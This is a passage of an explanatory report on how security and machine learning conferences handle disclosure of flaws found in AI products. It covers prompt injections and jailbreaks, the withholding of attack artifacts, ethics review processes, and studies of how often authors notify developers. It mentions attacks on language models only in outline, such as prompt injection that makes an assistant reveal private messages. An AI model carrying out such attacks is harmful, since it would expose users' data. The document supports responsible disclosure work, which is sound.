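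A deadline counted back from publication gives developers a known minimum amount of notice, provided that authors treat a preprint as publication, but it lets authors wait through most of the review before telling them. USENIX Security's 2026 rule gets the report to developers sooner but doesn't guarantee them any time before a preprint appears. A conference could combine the two by requiring notice before submission and at least 30 days between that notice and the first public version, but none of the four leading conferences does.

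### Ten conferences' calls since 2018

Most security conferences have had vaguer rules than these, or none. Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten leading security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026 to see whether they required disclosure and for what kinds of problem. Most calls contained no specific requirement, and none explicitly required authors to disclose privacy problems, such as an app that collects more data than it should.

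The history varies a good deal between conferences:

- IEEE S&P's calls have covered the disclosure of vulnerabilities since 2018, and USENIX Security used the same text until 2022.
- NDSS has long asked authors to discuss a plan for disclosing high-impact flaws. NDSS let authors either report a disclosure or discuss a plan in 2026, and kept that sentence for 2027.
- ACM CCS asked only for "due diligence" to limit harm until 2026, when it named responsible disclosure as one possible step.
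- The Annual Computer Security Applications Conference first raised disclosure in 2023, as one of several things that authors could discuss.
- The European Symposium on Security and Privacy asked authors to follow responsible disclosure practices from 2022 to 2025, but dropped this when it shortened its ethics section for 2026.
- The European Symposium on Research in Computer Security mentioned neither ethics nor disclosure in any call that Koch and colleagues could find.

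The four leading conferences all addressed disclosure in some form for 2026, while several smaller ones did not. An author who dislikes the rules at a leading conference can therefore submit to a smaller, less prestigious one that has none.

Koch and colleagues describe USENIX Security's 2025 call as general in tone, with no explicit mention of security or privacy issues. That may be true of the call itself, but the ethics guidelines published with it include a passage on vulnerabilities and warn that late disclosure can lead to rejection. An author who read only the call could have missed this warning.

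Koch and colleagues also say that peer review at all major security conferences requires disclosure, which doesn't match what they found in the calls for papers. The most likely explanation is that reviewers expect disclosure even without a written rule. Most of the security papers in their small sample reported notifying those responsible, including some at conferences with no such rule, so much of the disclosure in security seems to be a matter of custom.

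### How research ethics committees work

In 2022, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security became the first leading security conferences to set up research ethics committees. A year earlier, IEEE S&P had accepted a paper by researchers who deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel without asking its developers for consent. Nine of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the resulting controversy, though one thought it had only sped up a change already under way. NDSS now has a committee as well. At ACM CCS, the chairs of each subject area handle ethical questions.

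A committee normally sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it. One or two members then read it and ask the authors questions through the submission website, which hides the authors' names. The committee can recommend rejection, but the program chairs decide. In a few cases, chairs have published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. Such a statement doesn't appear on a preprint, which may be the version most people read.

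Hantke and colleagues studied how well this works by analyzing 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four leading conferences and interviewing ten senior and ten junior researchers. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, so the interviews are better evidence of how the process works than of how many researchers hold each view.

Interviewees widely agreed that conferences need the power to reject unethical work, but most saw it as a last resort. They distinguished harm that authors can still prevent from harm they can't undo. Authors who forgot to notify a developer can often send the report during review and tell the committee, but those who mistreated participants in an experiment can't repair this. One ethics chair supported rejecting a paper for a missing disclosure if the call for papers had clearly required it.

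Letting authors notify the developer after submission is good for users, who gain more from a late report than from a rejected paper and no report. But authors who expect nothing worse than an awkward question from the committee have less reason to report early. If authors submitted a paper to USENIX Security on August 25, 2026, and didn't notify the developer until the rebuttal period started on November 5, the developer lost 72 days.

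Whether anyone asks the question depends on the reviewers. Hantke and colleagues heard concerns that reviewers who concentrate on technical content overlook ethical problems, and one person suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. Even then, a committee would see a paper only after the research was done. Some junior researchers wanted advice earlier, but two senior researchers said that a service offering it had closed because few people used it.

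Committees can also disagree. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one leading conference and accepted at another. Half of the interviewees complained that a conference's guidelines changed from year to year. A single committee for all four conferences was popular, with an average rating of 4 out of 5, but several interviewees doubted that it was practical. Hantke and colleagues instead propose a shared body to coordinate policy and have started a public wiki on research ethics.

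The people interviewed thought their field had more experience with disclosure than with any other ethical question. They considered guidelines useful for newcomers but wanted room for exceptions, for example because some companies had broken embargoes and hardware makers may need much longer to fix a flaw. USENIX Security might have accepted a company's record of breaking embargoes as a reason to delay notifying it in 2026, if the authors could show that an early report would put users at risk.

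### When the artifact is the attack

Conferences also want authors to share their artifacts so that reviewers can check the results and other researchers can build on them. The artifact of an attack paper is often a ready-to-run version of the attack.

| Conference | When authors share artifacts | Accepted reasons for withholding them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security 2026 | At submission | Nobody has deployed defenses yet; licenses; harm to people studied |
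| USENIX Security 2027 | Within three days of submission | Adversarial risk; licenses; harm to people studied |
| ACM CCS 2026, second cycle | Within three days of submission | Responsible disclosure; premature release of an attack; licenses; safety or privacy |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Encouraged at submission | Sharing is optional |
| NDSS 2027 | Encouraged after acceptance | Sharing is optional |

USENIX Security and ACM CCS require authors who withhold an artifact to explain why in an open science appendix. USENIX has kept this appendix mandatory for 2027 even though the ethics appendix is now optional. An author must therefore explain why code is missing but need not say whether the developer knows about the flaw.

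ACM CCS warns that, despite the exemptions, reviewers may reject a paper if they can't check a central claim and find the authors' reasons unconvincing. It encourages authors to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts instead. For a prompt injection, authors could supply the test environment and the code that measures success, and replace the planted instructions with harmless ones that show the same weakness.

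In its 2027 call, USENIX asks authors to give reviewers everything they can and to state which artifacts they won't later release to the public. Only the assigned reviewers may open them. Reviewers can then check the attack without the authors publishing it, though a few more people have access to it before the developer has a fix.

Both conferences want authors to put artifacts on an anonymous website that doesn't track visitors, and to include the link in the paper. This preserves anonymity but weakens the protection, because anyone who obtains the paper also obtains the link, and the authors can't see who has followed it. In the January 2026 breach at ACM CCS, links in the stolen papers could have led the attacker to more code. ACM CCS allows authors to give reviewers login details, and authors should do so if the flaw hasn't been fixed.

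Reporting a flaw early can also keep reviewers from reproducing the attack. Suppose the doctoral student reports the email assistant's flaw on September 1, the company blocks the attack in October, and the student submits the paper to USENIX in January. The attack will fail when a reviewer runs the code. Authors can't update their artifacts after the grace period, so the student should record the assistant's responses, with dates, before reporting the flaw. Recordings are weaker evidence than a live test because they are easier to fake, but they give reviewers something to examine.

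The 2026 exemption at USENIX Security covered the time before someone deploys defenses. That time usually ends for a software bug when a patch comes out, but it may never end for a model flaw with no full fix. Authors could use this to withhold their code forever, and nobody could test their claims properly. Authors would do better to name a condition for release, such as the developer retiring the model or a filter blocking most attempts, along with a date on which they will reconsider.

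### A flaw with no full fix

The duty to notify a developer doesn't depend on whether the developer can fix the flaw. Under its 2026 rule, USENIX Security asked authors to report the outcome of a disclosure "if any", so a paper could be published even if the company refused to act or never answered. The ethics appendix also had to cover harms that the authors could not prevent. A paper on a flaw without a fix could therefore satisfy the rule by describing what the developer did to limit the damage, what risk remained, and why the authors thought publishing was better than waiting.

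Authors and reviewers may still disagree about whether a model flaw is a vulnerability. IEEE S&P's rule covers software bugs, hardware weaknesses and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which is broad enough to include an attack on a commercial chatbot. USENIX Security invites papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection, but its passage on disclosure doesn't mention them. Several developers refuse to treat jailbreaks as security flaws, but that is a weak excuse for not notifying them, because the conferences' rules are meant to protect people and don't depend on how a company classifies bug reports.

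Koch and colleagues offer a better test, although they devised it for privacy research. They argue that mandatory disclosure makes sense where researchers can assume that a flaw will cause harm if nobody fixes it. That assumption is fair for an attack that makes an assistant reveal private messages, or a jailbreak that gets detailed help with a weapon, but not for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear. Researchers who are unsure should still send a short report, because it takes little effort.

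Deciding whom to notify can be harder when an attack works on many models. ACM CCS wants papers on the security of machine learning to show that an attack works across different kinds of model, and USENIX Security asks authors to address how general an attack is. A more general attack therefore improves a paper's chances, but it also means more companies to warn. Koch and colleagues name four kinds of recipient for a report on ordinary software: the supplier of a component, the developer of the product, the platform that distributes it, and public authorities. For an AI product, the supplier might be the company that trained the model.

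An author can't find every product built on every affected model. A reasonable minimum would be to notify each company whose model or product the paper tests, and to ask a coordinator to reach the other affected companies. If the weakness is in something that nobody owns, such as gradient descent, reviewers may not be able to expect more than a report to a coordinator.

Several security conferences are reluctant to accept papers about attacks on AI models. NDSS welcomes work on the security of AI systems but may reject a paper without review if its main contribution is to AI. ACM CCS excludes collections of examples and trial-and-error tests, which would rule out many jailbreak papers. ACM ASIACCS 2027 discourages submissions that focus mainly on machine learning. Researchers are more likely to submit attack papers to a machine learning conference, where the security conferences' disclosure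 rules don't apply.

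## Impact statements and ethics review at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences' publication ethics rules grew out of a debate about the effects of AI on society, so they cover bias, consent and surveillance in some detail but barely address unfixed flaws. NeurIPS has the best-documented process. Its Code of Ethics includes one sentence about notifying the owner of a system attacked in a paper.

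### The broader-impact statement of 2020

Hecht and 11 co-authors proposed in *It's Time to Do Something* (2018) that peer review in computing require researchers to discuss the negative effects of their work along with the positive ones. They expected this to encourage research and policy that reduced the harm. In 2020 NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea, requiring every paper to include a broader-impact statement, a section on its possible good and bad consequences for society.

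The impact statement did not count toward the page limit, and researchers submitting theoretical work could write that it was not applicable. The official template's suggested topics were who might benefit, who might be disadvantaged, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method exploited biases in its data. Researchers who had attacked a company's product could cover all of these topics without mentioning whether the company knew about the attack.

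Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90% of the papers included some attempt at one. Statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest were just "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words long and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications.

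Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. On average, a statement used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, because an author can praise a medical application without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed the same tendency when they read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme. Some authors left out negative effects, declared that there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. The most common concerns in that sample were bias (24% of statements), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). The environment and interpretability came up in 10% each, and labor in 6%.

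Machine learning researchers usually discuss attacks in terms of robustness, so many authors were familiar with the subject. The template did not cover the separate question of whom to warn about a particular attack.

The statements drew many objections. Some reviewers complained on social media about the quality of the statements. The consequences of basic research are hard to foresee, and the official guidance was thin. Some authors seem to have confused the statements with the impact sections of grant applications, which are supposed to advertise benefits. Nobody set a minimum standard for the statements, and authors had an incentive to play down risks that might embarrass them or their employers.

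Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement and just under half less than one. But 16% had asked for outside help, and some supporters of the requirement thought its most valuable part was having to think about the question.

### The checklist that replaced it

NeurIPS dropped the impact statement after a year. The 2021 chairs said that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed impacts. The chairs introduced a checklist that also covers reproducibility and research practice.

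Far fewer authors wrote about consequences once they no longer needed a separate section. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. Their automated search could have missed discussions that used other words, but they read a dozen of the remaining papers and found none.

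Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions. Authors described harm by malicious users in 14% of them and proposed a way to reduce some harm in 11%. They had put such a proposal into practice in only five papers (2.2%). Many authors wrote as if misuse were beyond their control. That may be true of a general method for generating images, but researchers who publish an attack can at least report it to the developer.

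NeurIPS no longer requires a separate broader-impact statement. For 2026, authors still had to complete the checklist and consider possible negative effects, which they could discuss anywhere in the paper or, where appropriate, in the supplementary material.

### An attack paper at NeurIPS in 2026

Suppose a team submits a paper to NeurIPS in May 2026 about an attack on a commercial chatbot and has not told the developer. The team first fills in the conference's checklist, which goes at the end of the paper and does not count toward the nine-page limit. One standard question is whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Reviewers can see the answers, according to NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist*.

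Answering "no" to a question is usually not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS wants reviewers to reward authors who are open about their work's limitations and possible harms, which encourages honest answers. But the team could have answered "yes" without reading as far as the code's sentence on vulnerabilities.

Reviewers had from May 29 to June 25 to read the paper, and any reviewer or area chair could flag it for a possible violation of the code. The rule for flagging was narrower in the evaluations and datasets track, the natural place for a benchmark of jailbreaks. NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers there to flag a paper only if it seemed to raise an issue under the code and they were not confident enough to judge how serious it was or suggest a remedy. Confident reviewers were supposed to address the issue in their own reviews.

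Relying on reviewers to flag papers saves ethics specialists time, and a reviewer with a background in security can ask the team whether the developer knows about the attack. But a reviewer who has never heard of coordinated disclosure will not notice that anything is missing, and so will neither flag the paper nor ask.

Ethics reviewers assessed flagged papers between July 6 and July 20, or in an emergency period that ran until August 13. NeurIPS (2026) asked each reviewer to take up to five papers. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) asks reviewers to check whether the flagged concern is valid, look for other concerns, and judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. Authors don't have to remove a risk completely, which helps those who have found a flaw with no full fix.

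The team received its reviews on July 22 and could discuss them with the reviewers until August 3. During that time it could notify the developer and tell the reviewers it had done so, but it could not upload a revised paper.

At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers only give advice. The area chair weighs their comments along with the technical reviews and decides with a senior area chair, but the program chairs make the final decision. They can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, though the conference reserves this for rare cases of gross violation. When it has happened, the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

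An ordinary reviewer may have more influence over the outcome than an ethics reviewer. The two highest scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and the scoring scale lists an unaddressed ethical consideration as one example of a reason to give the lowest score. A reviewer who thinks the researchers should have notified the developer can therefore get the paper rejected by giving it a low score, and that rejection would not appear in any count of ethics cases.

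NeurIPS may investigate an accepted paper at any time, even after publication, and can revoke its status. This could be important for attack papers, because the developer is best placed to report that nobody contacted it but may not see the paper until it is public.

### How many papers the process stops

The latest available counts are from 2023 for flagged papers and from 2021 for papers rejected on ethical grounds. The 2020 figures come from the organizers' own account, quoted at length in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a blog about computational complexity. The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from NeurIPS (2023).

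| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Accepted with ethical conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13, counting only those with strong technical reviews | 7 | 4 |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 474 | No figure | No figure |
| 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 | No figure | No figure |

In 2020, ethics reviewers saw only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted. In 2021 they saw every flagged paper, so the jump from 13 papers to 265 does not mean that research became less ethical.

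The process was also stronger than one rejection out of 265 makes it look. Only 16% of the flagged papers, or about 42, were eventually accepted, and most of the others failed for other reasons or their authors withdrew them. The chairs therefore rejected one of roughly 43 papers that were good enough to publish and imposed conditions on eight. All eight met their conditions. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, reviewers flagged ten papers and the conference rejected one, partly for ethical reasons.

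Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. This is hard to reconcile with the four rejections the organizers reported. They may have been thinking of the impact statement, since a poor statement was not grounds for rejection.

The later figures are less complete. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that four papers on datasets had problems severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The ethics chairs left the decision to the chairs of the datasets track, and the report doesn't give the outcome. It also puts the number of flagged papers for the year at 500, slightly more than the 474 that NeurIPS reported in 2023.

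NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) has no figures on ethics review. The main track received 21,575 submissions that year. If reviewers flagged them at the 2023 rate of 3.2%, about 690 papers went to ethics review.

Nobody has published a count of attack papers among the flagged papers. Reviewers flagged 51 main-track papers for privacy and security in 2021, 63 in 2022 and 91 in 2023, but that category also includes problems with consent and personal data. Bengio and colleagues list undisclosed attacks among the most common issues at NeurIPS. In their example, researchers attacked a publicly deployed system and did not adequately inform those responsible for it before publication. So the organizers knew about the problem in 2021, two years before the conference adopted its current code.

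### How reliably reviewers flag papers

The 2021 conference also produced unusually good evidence on whether reviewers flag the right papers. In an experiment on the consistency of peer review, two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. If one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a one in seven chance that the other had too.

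Some of the disagreement came from false alarms. For instance, reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked how the authors presented the results. When two ethics reviewers assessed the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed on whether there was one in another 26%. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent issue in 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track, and reviewers had given no explanation for flagging more than 112. NeurIPS has since required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern.

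The papers that reviewers missed are more worrying for disclosure. Late in the 2021 review process, the chairs searched submissions for retracted datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and found papers that should have gone to ethics review. They recommended that future chairs search systematically for common problems. Searching for commercial model names alongside words such as "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" would probably find most attack papers, and the chairs could then ask every author the same question.

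Organizers have deliberately avoided strict enforcement. Bengio and colleagues describe ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and Luccioni and colleagues prefer to guide authors with norms rather than penalize them. *The Ethics Board* warns that rejecting a paper for misconduct can be hard to distinguish from rejecting it because people dislike its results or the questions it asks. Attack papers are particularly exposed to this risk because their results are unwelcome to someone. But a reviewer can ask whether and when the authors told the developer without judging whether the attack was worth studying.

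### The sentence on disclosure

According to the Code of Ethics that NeurIPS adopted in April 2023, authors whose papers reveal a security flaw "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". It is unclear how binding this is and whether reviewers can penalize a missing disclosure. The preamble describes the code as a set of practices that authors must adopt, and NeurIPS reserves the right to reject work that violates it. However, the disclosure sentence uses "should" and appears in a list of measures that NeurIPS only proposes.

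The bigger difficulty is that the sentence lets the company that owns the system decide what the duty requires. That works well if the company has a clear reporting procedure and agrees to a reasonable publication date.

Read literally, the sentence requires nothing of the author if the owner has no procedure, which Piao and colleagues found was true of more than a third of companies that sell AI products. Users of the least prepared companies therefore get the least protection. Another part of the code partly covers this case by saying that authors whose research could open security vulnerabilities should take "concrete steps" to recommend or implement protection. The obvious step is to write to whatever address the company has, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and to describe the attempt in the paper.

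Some owners restrict publication. Microsoft's bounty terms forbid participants to submit a paper about an unfixed flaw to a conference, even for confidential review. If those terms count as the owner's disclosure procedure, an author who obeys the NeurIPS code cannot submit the paper to NeurIPS. It makes more sense to treat the bounty as an optional contract, and only the instructions on where to send a report and what to include as the procedure. A demand for permanent silence is also hard to call a disclosure procedure. But the code doesn't make either distinction, and a company could cite the code in a complaint to NeurIPS's hotline for reporting violations.

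Procedures that ask researchers to wait but set no deadline, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, cause a similar problem. The doctoral student who reported the email assistant's flaw on September 1 would have met the traditional standard by waiting until November 30. But if the company's procedure said to wait for its permission and the company had not yet given it, publishing on that date would break the NeurIPS rule as written. The problem is worse for a paper that attacks several companies' models, because the slowest company would determine when it could be published.

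NeurIPS could solve much of this by adding a time limit. Authors would follow the owner's reporting procedure, but could publish after 30 or 90 days if the two sides had not agreed on a date. Stating whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability would also help, since several developers exclude jailbreaks from their definitions.

It is unclear who counts as the owner when the attacked model has open weights. A researcher who downloads such a model and attacks it on a university computer has attacked a copy that the university runs. On a narrow reading, there is no outside owner and so no duty to tell anyone, even if thousands of companies have built the same model into their products. On a broad reading, all of those companies own affected systems, and the researcher could never find them all.

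A workable interpretation is that the author should notify the group that released the model and any company whose live product the paper tests. The group can fix the next version and warn the users it knows about. Waiting indefinitely makes little sense here because a fix will never reach every copy of the model, but a short wait still gives the larger companies time to put a filter around it.

The same list in the code also includes instructions to provide enough information for others to reproduce the results, and to make artifacts available for outside scrutiny. For an attack on a system with an unfixed flaw, this conflicts with notifying the developer first, and NeurIPS doesn't say which takes priority. Authors can avoid the conflict during review by submitting their code as confidential supplementary material, which reviewers may use only for reviewing. After acceptance, they have to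 decide for themselves how much to release.

### Rules at other machine learning conferences

Other machine learning conferences ask authors to think about harm but mostly do not mention disclosure. The table includes ACL Rolling Review, the shared service that reviews papers for ACL's conferences, and ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining.

| Conference | What authors provide on ethics | Who raises a concern | Rule on vulnerabilities |
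| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | Mandatory checklist | Reviewers and area chairs | Follow the system owner's disclosure procedures |
| ICML | Impact statement | Reviewers and area chairs | Silent |
| ICLR | Optional ethics statement | Reviewers and area chairs | Security is a possible topic; silent on notifying developers |
| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist with a question on risks | Reviewers and action editors | Silent |
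| ECML PKDD | Nothing specific in its code | Anyone, through the steering committee | Silent |

In recent years ICML has required a short statement on a paper's ethical aspects and consequences for society, similar to the one NeurIPS abandoned. ICML supplies a stock sentence for authors who think nothing needs special mention. An author who has attacked a live product should not be able to use that sentence honestly, but the instructions do not mention vulnerabilities or developers.

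ICLR encourages authors to add an ethics statement if their paper might raise concerns, and includes privacy and security among the possible topics. Its Code of Ethics lists general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, and seems to have no clause on telling a developer about a flaw.

ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), modeled on the ICLR code, says that authors should minimize negative consequences, including "threats to health, safety, personal security, and privacy". A prompt injection that exposes private messages is such a threat, so a reviewer could argue that the code implies a duty to notify the company. But the code doesn't specify whom to tell or how long to wait before publishing. The conference, in agreement with its steering committee, can refuse at any point to let authors present work that violates the code.

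ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* improves on the early NeurIPS process by requiring a justification whenever a reviewer or action editor (roughly equivalent to an area chair) flags a paper. Ethics chairs then consider the paper and pass it to ethics reviewers if necessary. ACL advises conferences to set aside at least two to three weeks for this and to enforce a strict cut-off for flagging papers. The cut-off protects ethics reviewers from late requests, but a reviewer who realizes during the final discussion that nobody has told the developer about the attack may be too late to request an ethics review.

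Outside NeurIPS, the closest thing to a duty to notify is in the professional code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which requires computing professionals to report signs of system risks that might result in harm. ACL has adopted the code, and FAccT (2026), the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, tells reviewers to base ethical concerns on it. The duty is broad enough to cover an attack on a chatbot, but the ACM wrote it mainly with employees and their managers in mind, and it sets no deadline for outside researchers to report.

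NeurIPS's disclosure rule is vague and rarely enforced in public, so an author gains little by submitting elsewhere to avoid it.

### When the preprint is already public

Ethics review begins after submission, so it comes too late to protect a notification window if the authors have already posted the paper. Suppose the team with the chatbot attack posted a preprint on May 29, 2026, the day NeurIPS reviewers started work. The main ethics review period began 38 days later, so by the time an ethics reviewer could have asked whether the developer knew, the attack had been public for longer than the 30-day window that some security teams now favor. The team saw its reviews 54 days after posting the preprint and the decision after 118 days.

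Once a paper is on arXiv, ethics reviewers' recommendations can only limit further damage. The research team can still write to the developer, which may have missed the preprint, and can hold back any code it has not yet released. It can also remove the most dangerous examples from the final conference version, but the original stays on arXiv. Rejecting the paper would deny the team some credit but would not make the attack any less available.

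Reviewers may not know that the paper is public, because NeurIPS forbids them to look for preprints. Ethics review generally follows the same rule. An ethics reviewer could therefore recommend notifying the developer before publication when the paper has already been public for weeks. The only permitted way to check is to ask the authors.

If there is no preprint, a reviewer's question can create a notification window, because NeurIPS keeps submissions confidential until decisions come out. If the team notified the developer on July 22, the day it received the reviews, the developer had 64 days before the decisions on September 24. That is shorter than a 90-day window but more than twice as long as a 30-day one. The team could also delay its preprint until the window ended.

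Ethics review at ICLR can hardly lead to advance notice for the developer, because papers are already public when their reviews come out. The developer could get advance notice only if the conference checked papers at submission, before releasing them.

Ethics review might still deter authors from publishing later attacks before developers have had time to respond, if those authors expect questions. The 2021 figures suggest that this deterrent is weak. Another committee would usually have missed the papers that one committee flagged, and very few flagged papers were rejected on ethical grounds. Authors who want to publish at a security conference next year may care more about their reputation there than about ethics review.

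The checklist has a better chance of changing what authors do, because they see it before they submit. For papers that attack a deployed system, NeurIPS could add a question asking when the authors notified the developer and when the paper became or will become public. Neither date identifies the authors. Reviewers would then know how much notice the developer had, and authors who had forgotten about disclosure would be reminded while the paper was still private. The checklist comes too late for authors who post preprints well before the deadline, unless they remember it from the previous year.

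## How often authors report notifying developers

Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers who attack commercial AI models notify the developer before publishing, but three studies of other groups of papers give some idea. Lent and colleagues read papers on the security of language models. Koch and colleagues read papers that looked for security or privacy problems, mostly in ordinary software and websites. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) covers everything the four leading security conferences published in 2024.

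| Study | Papers read | Papers that report telling those responsible | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lent and colleagues | 80 on language-model security, 2019–2024 | 0 | 0% |
| Koch and colleagues, security | 23 from ten conferences, 2018–2025 | 16 told everyone responsible, 1 told some | 70% told everyone |
| Koch and colleagues, privacy | 19 from the same conferences, 2018–2025 | 4 told everyone responsible, 3 told some | 21% told everyone |
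| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 on all security topics, 2024 | 257 mention disclosing a flaw | 22% |

Most of the spread between 0% and 70% comes from which papers the researchers read and what they counted as notice.

### Papers with a flaw to disclose

The 22% looks low because it is a share of all papers, including those that had no flaw to disclose. Of the 1,154 papers, 839 did not discuss ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues explain that most of these offered theory, proofs, better system designs or ways of detecting flaws, and did not report a specific vulnerability. The codebook had a separate label for papers that discuss a vulnerability. Those papers would have made a better denominator, but the results tables give only the number of papers that mention a disclosure.

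Koch and colleagues tried to keep only papers whose authors had looked for problems. For the security group, they searched titles and abstracts for "vulnerability" together with any form of "detect", then read the abstracts and dropped papers that were out of scope. They grouped each year's conferences by type of disclosure rule and picked one paper at random from each group.

Six of the resulting 23 papers reported no disclosure, but two of them explained why. For one, the newest version of the software already fixed all the flaws. For the other, the flaws were in programs on a blockchain, and the authors had nobody to contact because of anonymity. Excluding those two papers raises the share whose authors told everyone responsible from 70% to 76%.

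The two studies are more consistent than their percentages suggest. If 70% of authors who find a flaw report disclosing it, 257 disclosures imply about 370 papers with a flaw, or roughly a third of those published in 2024. That is plausible, but the 70% comes from only 23 papers. Even if those were a simple random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 84%.

The 2024 figures also differ between conferences:

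| Conference | Papers | Papers that mention a disclosure | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security | 416 | 118 | 28% |
| NDSS | 140 | 33 | 24% |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 54 | 20% |
| ACM CCS | 329 | 52 | 16% |

ACM CCS had the lowest share of the four conferences, and was the only one whose call for papers that year did not mention vulnerability disclosure. Its share was 16%, compared with 25% for the other three combined, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But ACM CCS may have published fewer papers that found flaws, so this is only weak evidence that a written rule changes what authors do.

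The privacy papers are better evidence that custom matters. They came from the same set of conferences, but only four of the 19 reported notifying everyone responsible, including one of the five at USENIX Security. Koch and colleagues found these papers by searching for the names of two privacy laws along with words such as "violation", so the sample favors studies of whether companies obey the law. Their authors had usually identified a company they could notify, but had no shared custom of doing so.

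Attacks on AI models could resemble either group. Judging by their titles, none of the 23 security papers is about attacking an AI model. They cover products such as browser extensions, USB software and web applications, whose makers generally agree that such problems are flaws. Many AI developers don't consider a jailbreak a flaw, so 70% is probably too high a guess for attacks on models.

### Papers with nobody to notify

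Lent and colleagues took their 80 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of peer-reviewed research on language technology. They searched for "security" combined with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", and left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. They looked for a statement about disclosure in each paper's introduction, conclusion, ethics and limitations sections, and footnotes. If they found none, they searched the whole text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

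None of the 80 papers reviewed contains an outright declaration of coordinated disclosure. The result is solid for this literature because the sample includes about 35% of the comparable papers at the main language conferences. If the sample were random, the true share of papers with such a declaration would very likely be below 4%.

None of the 80 papers reported notifying a developer, but not all of them had reason to. Some proposed defenses, and many of the attacks were on small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was no other developer to notify. Other attacks were on BERT and RoBERTa, older language models from Google and Meta that anyone can download. Lent and colleagues think the two companies should still hear about flaws in these models because they remain in wide use.

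The papers on OpenAI's commercial models would be the most useful here. Lent and colleagues say these papers also don't make clear whether anyone told the company, but they don't give a separate count. Their chart groups all GPT models together, including paid services such as GPT-3.5 and free downloads such as GPT-2. They published their notes on each paper, so someone could find the papers that attack commercial models and reread them.

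The sample probably includes few attacks on current chatbots. The search terms didn't include "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", and Lent and colleagues left out preprints because nobody had reviewed them. They suspect that ethical standards are worse outside peer-reviewed venues. That may be true, but preprints would also include more of these attacks, where the researchers have an obvious company to notify.

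Some of the other omissions they found are harder to excuse. In about 37% of the papers (30), the authors warned that somebody could misuse the work, but none of them reported warning a developer. Just over half of the papers (41) did not discuss ethics, and 36% had no usable public code because the authors offered none, the link was broken or the repository was empty. Some authors may have withheld their code for safety, but readers can't distinguish them from authors who never got around to uploading it.

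Researchers who attack academic work can also notify the people behind it. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers broke the defenses proposed in 13 papers and told all the papers' authors before publishing. Authors from 12 of the papers replied and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate. The researchers did not believe that any deployed system relied on these defenses, so the notice did little for users, but it gave the people who knew each defense best a chance to catch mistakes. A study that counts only messages to companies would miss notices like these.

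### What a paper's silence means

All three studies rely on what authors wrote. An author may have notified a developer and not mentioned it.

Koch and colleagues think authors are unlikely to notify a developer without mentioning it in their paper, because some privacy researchers mentioned their disclosures even though no rule required it. That shows only that some authors do so voluntarily. The stronger argument for security papers is that reviewers expect to read about disclosure, so authors who notified somebody have a strong reason to mention it. If a security paper doesn't mention disclosure, the omission is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody sent a report.

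If a paper doesn't mention notifying the developer, that is weaker evidence that nobody was notified when the paper appears at a language or machine learning conference, where submission forms mostly don't include a question about it. An author short of space may cut the sentence because reviewers won't expect it. Some authors notify the developer after the final version is due. Others may have reported the attack through a bounty program that keeps all reports confidential, and may not be free to mention it.

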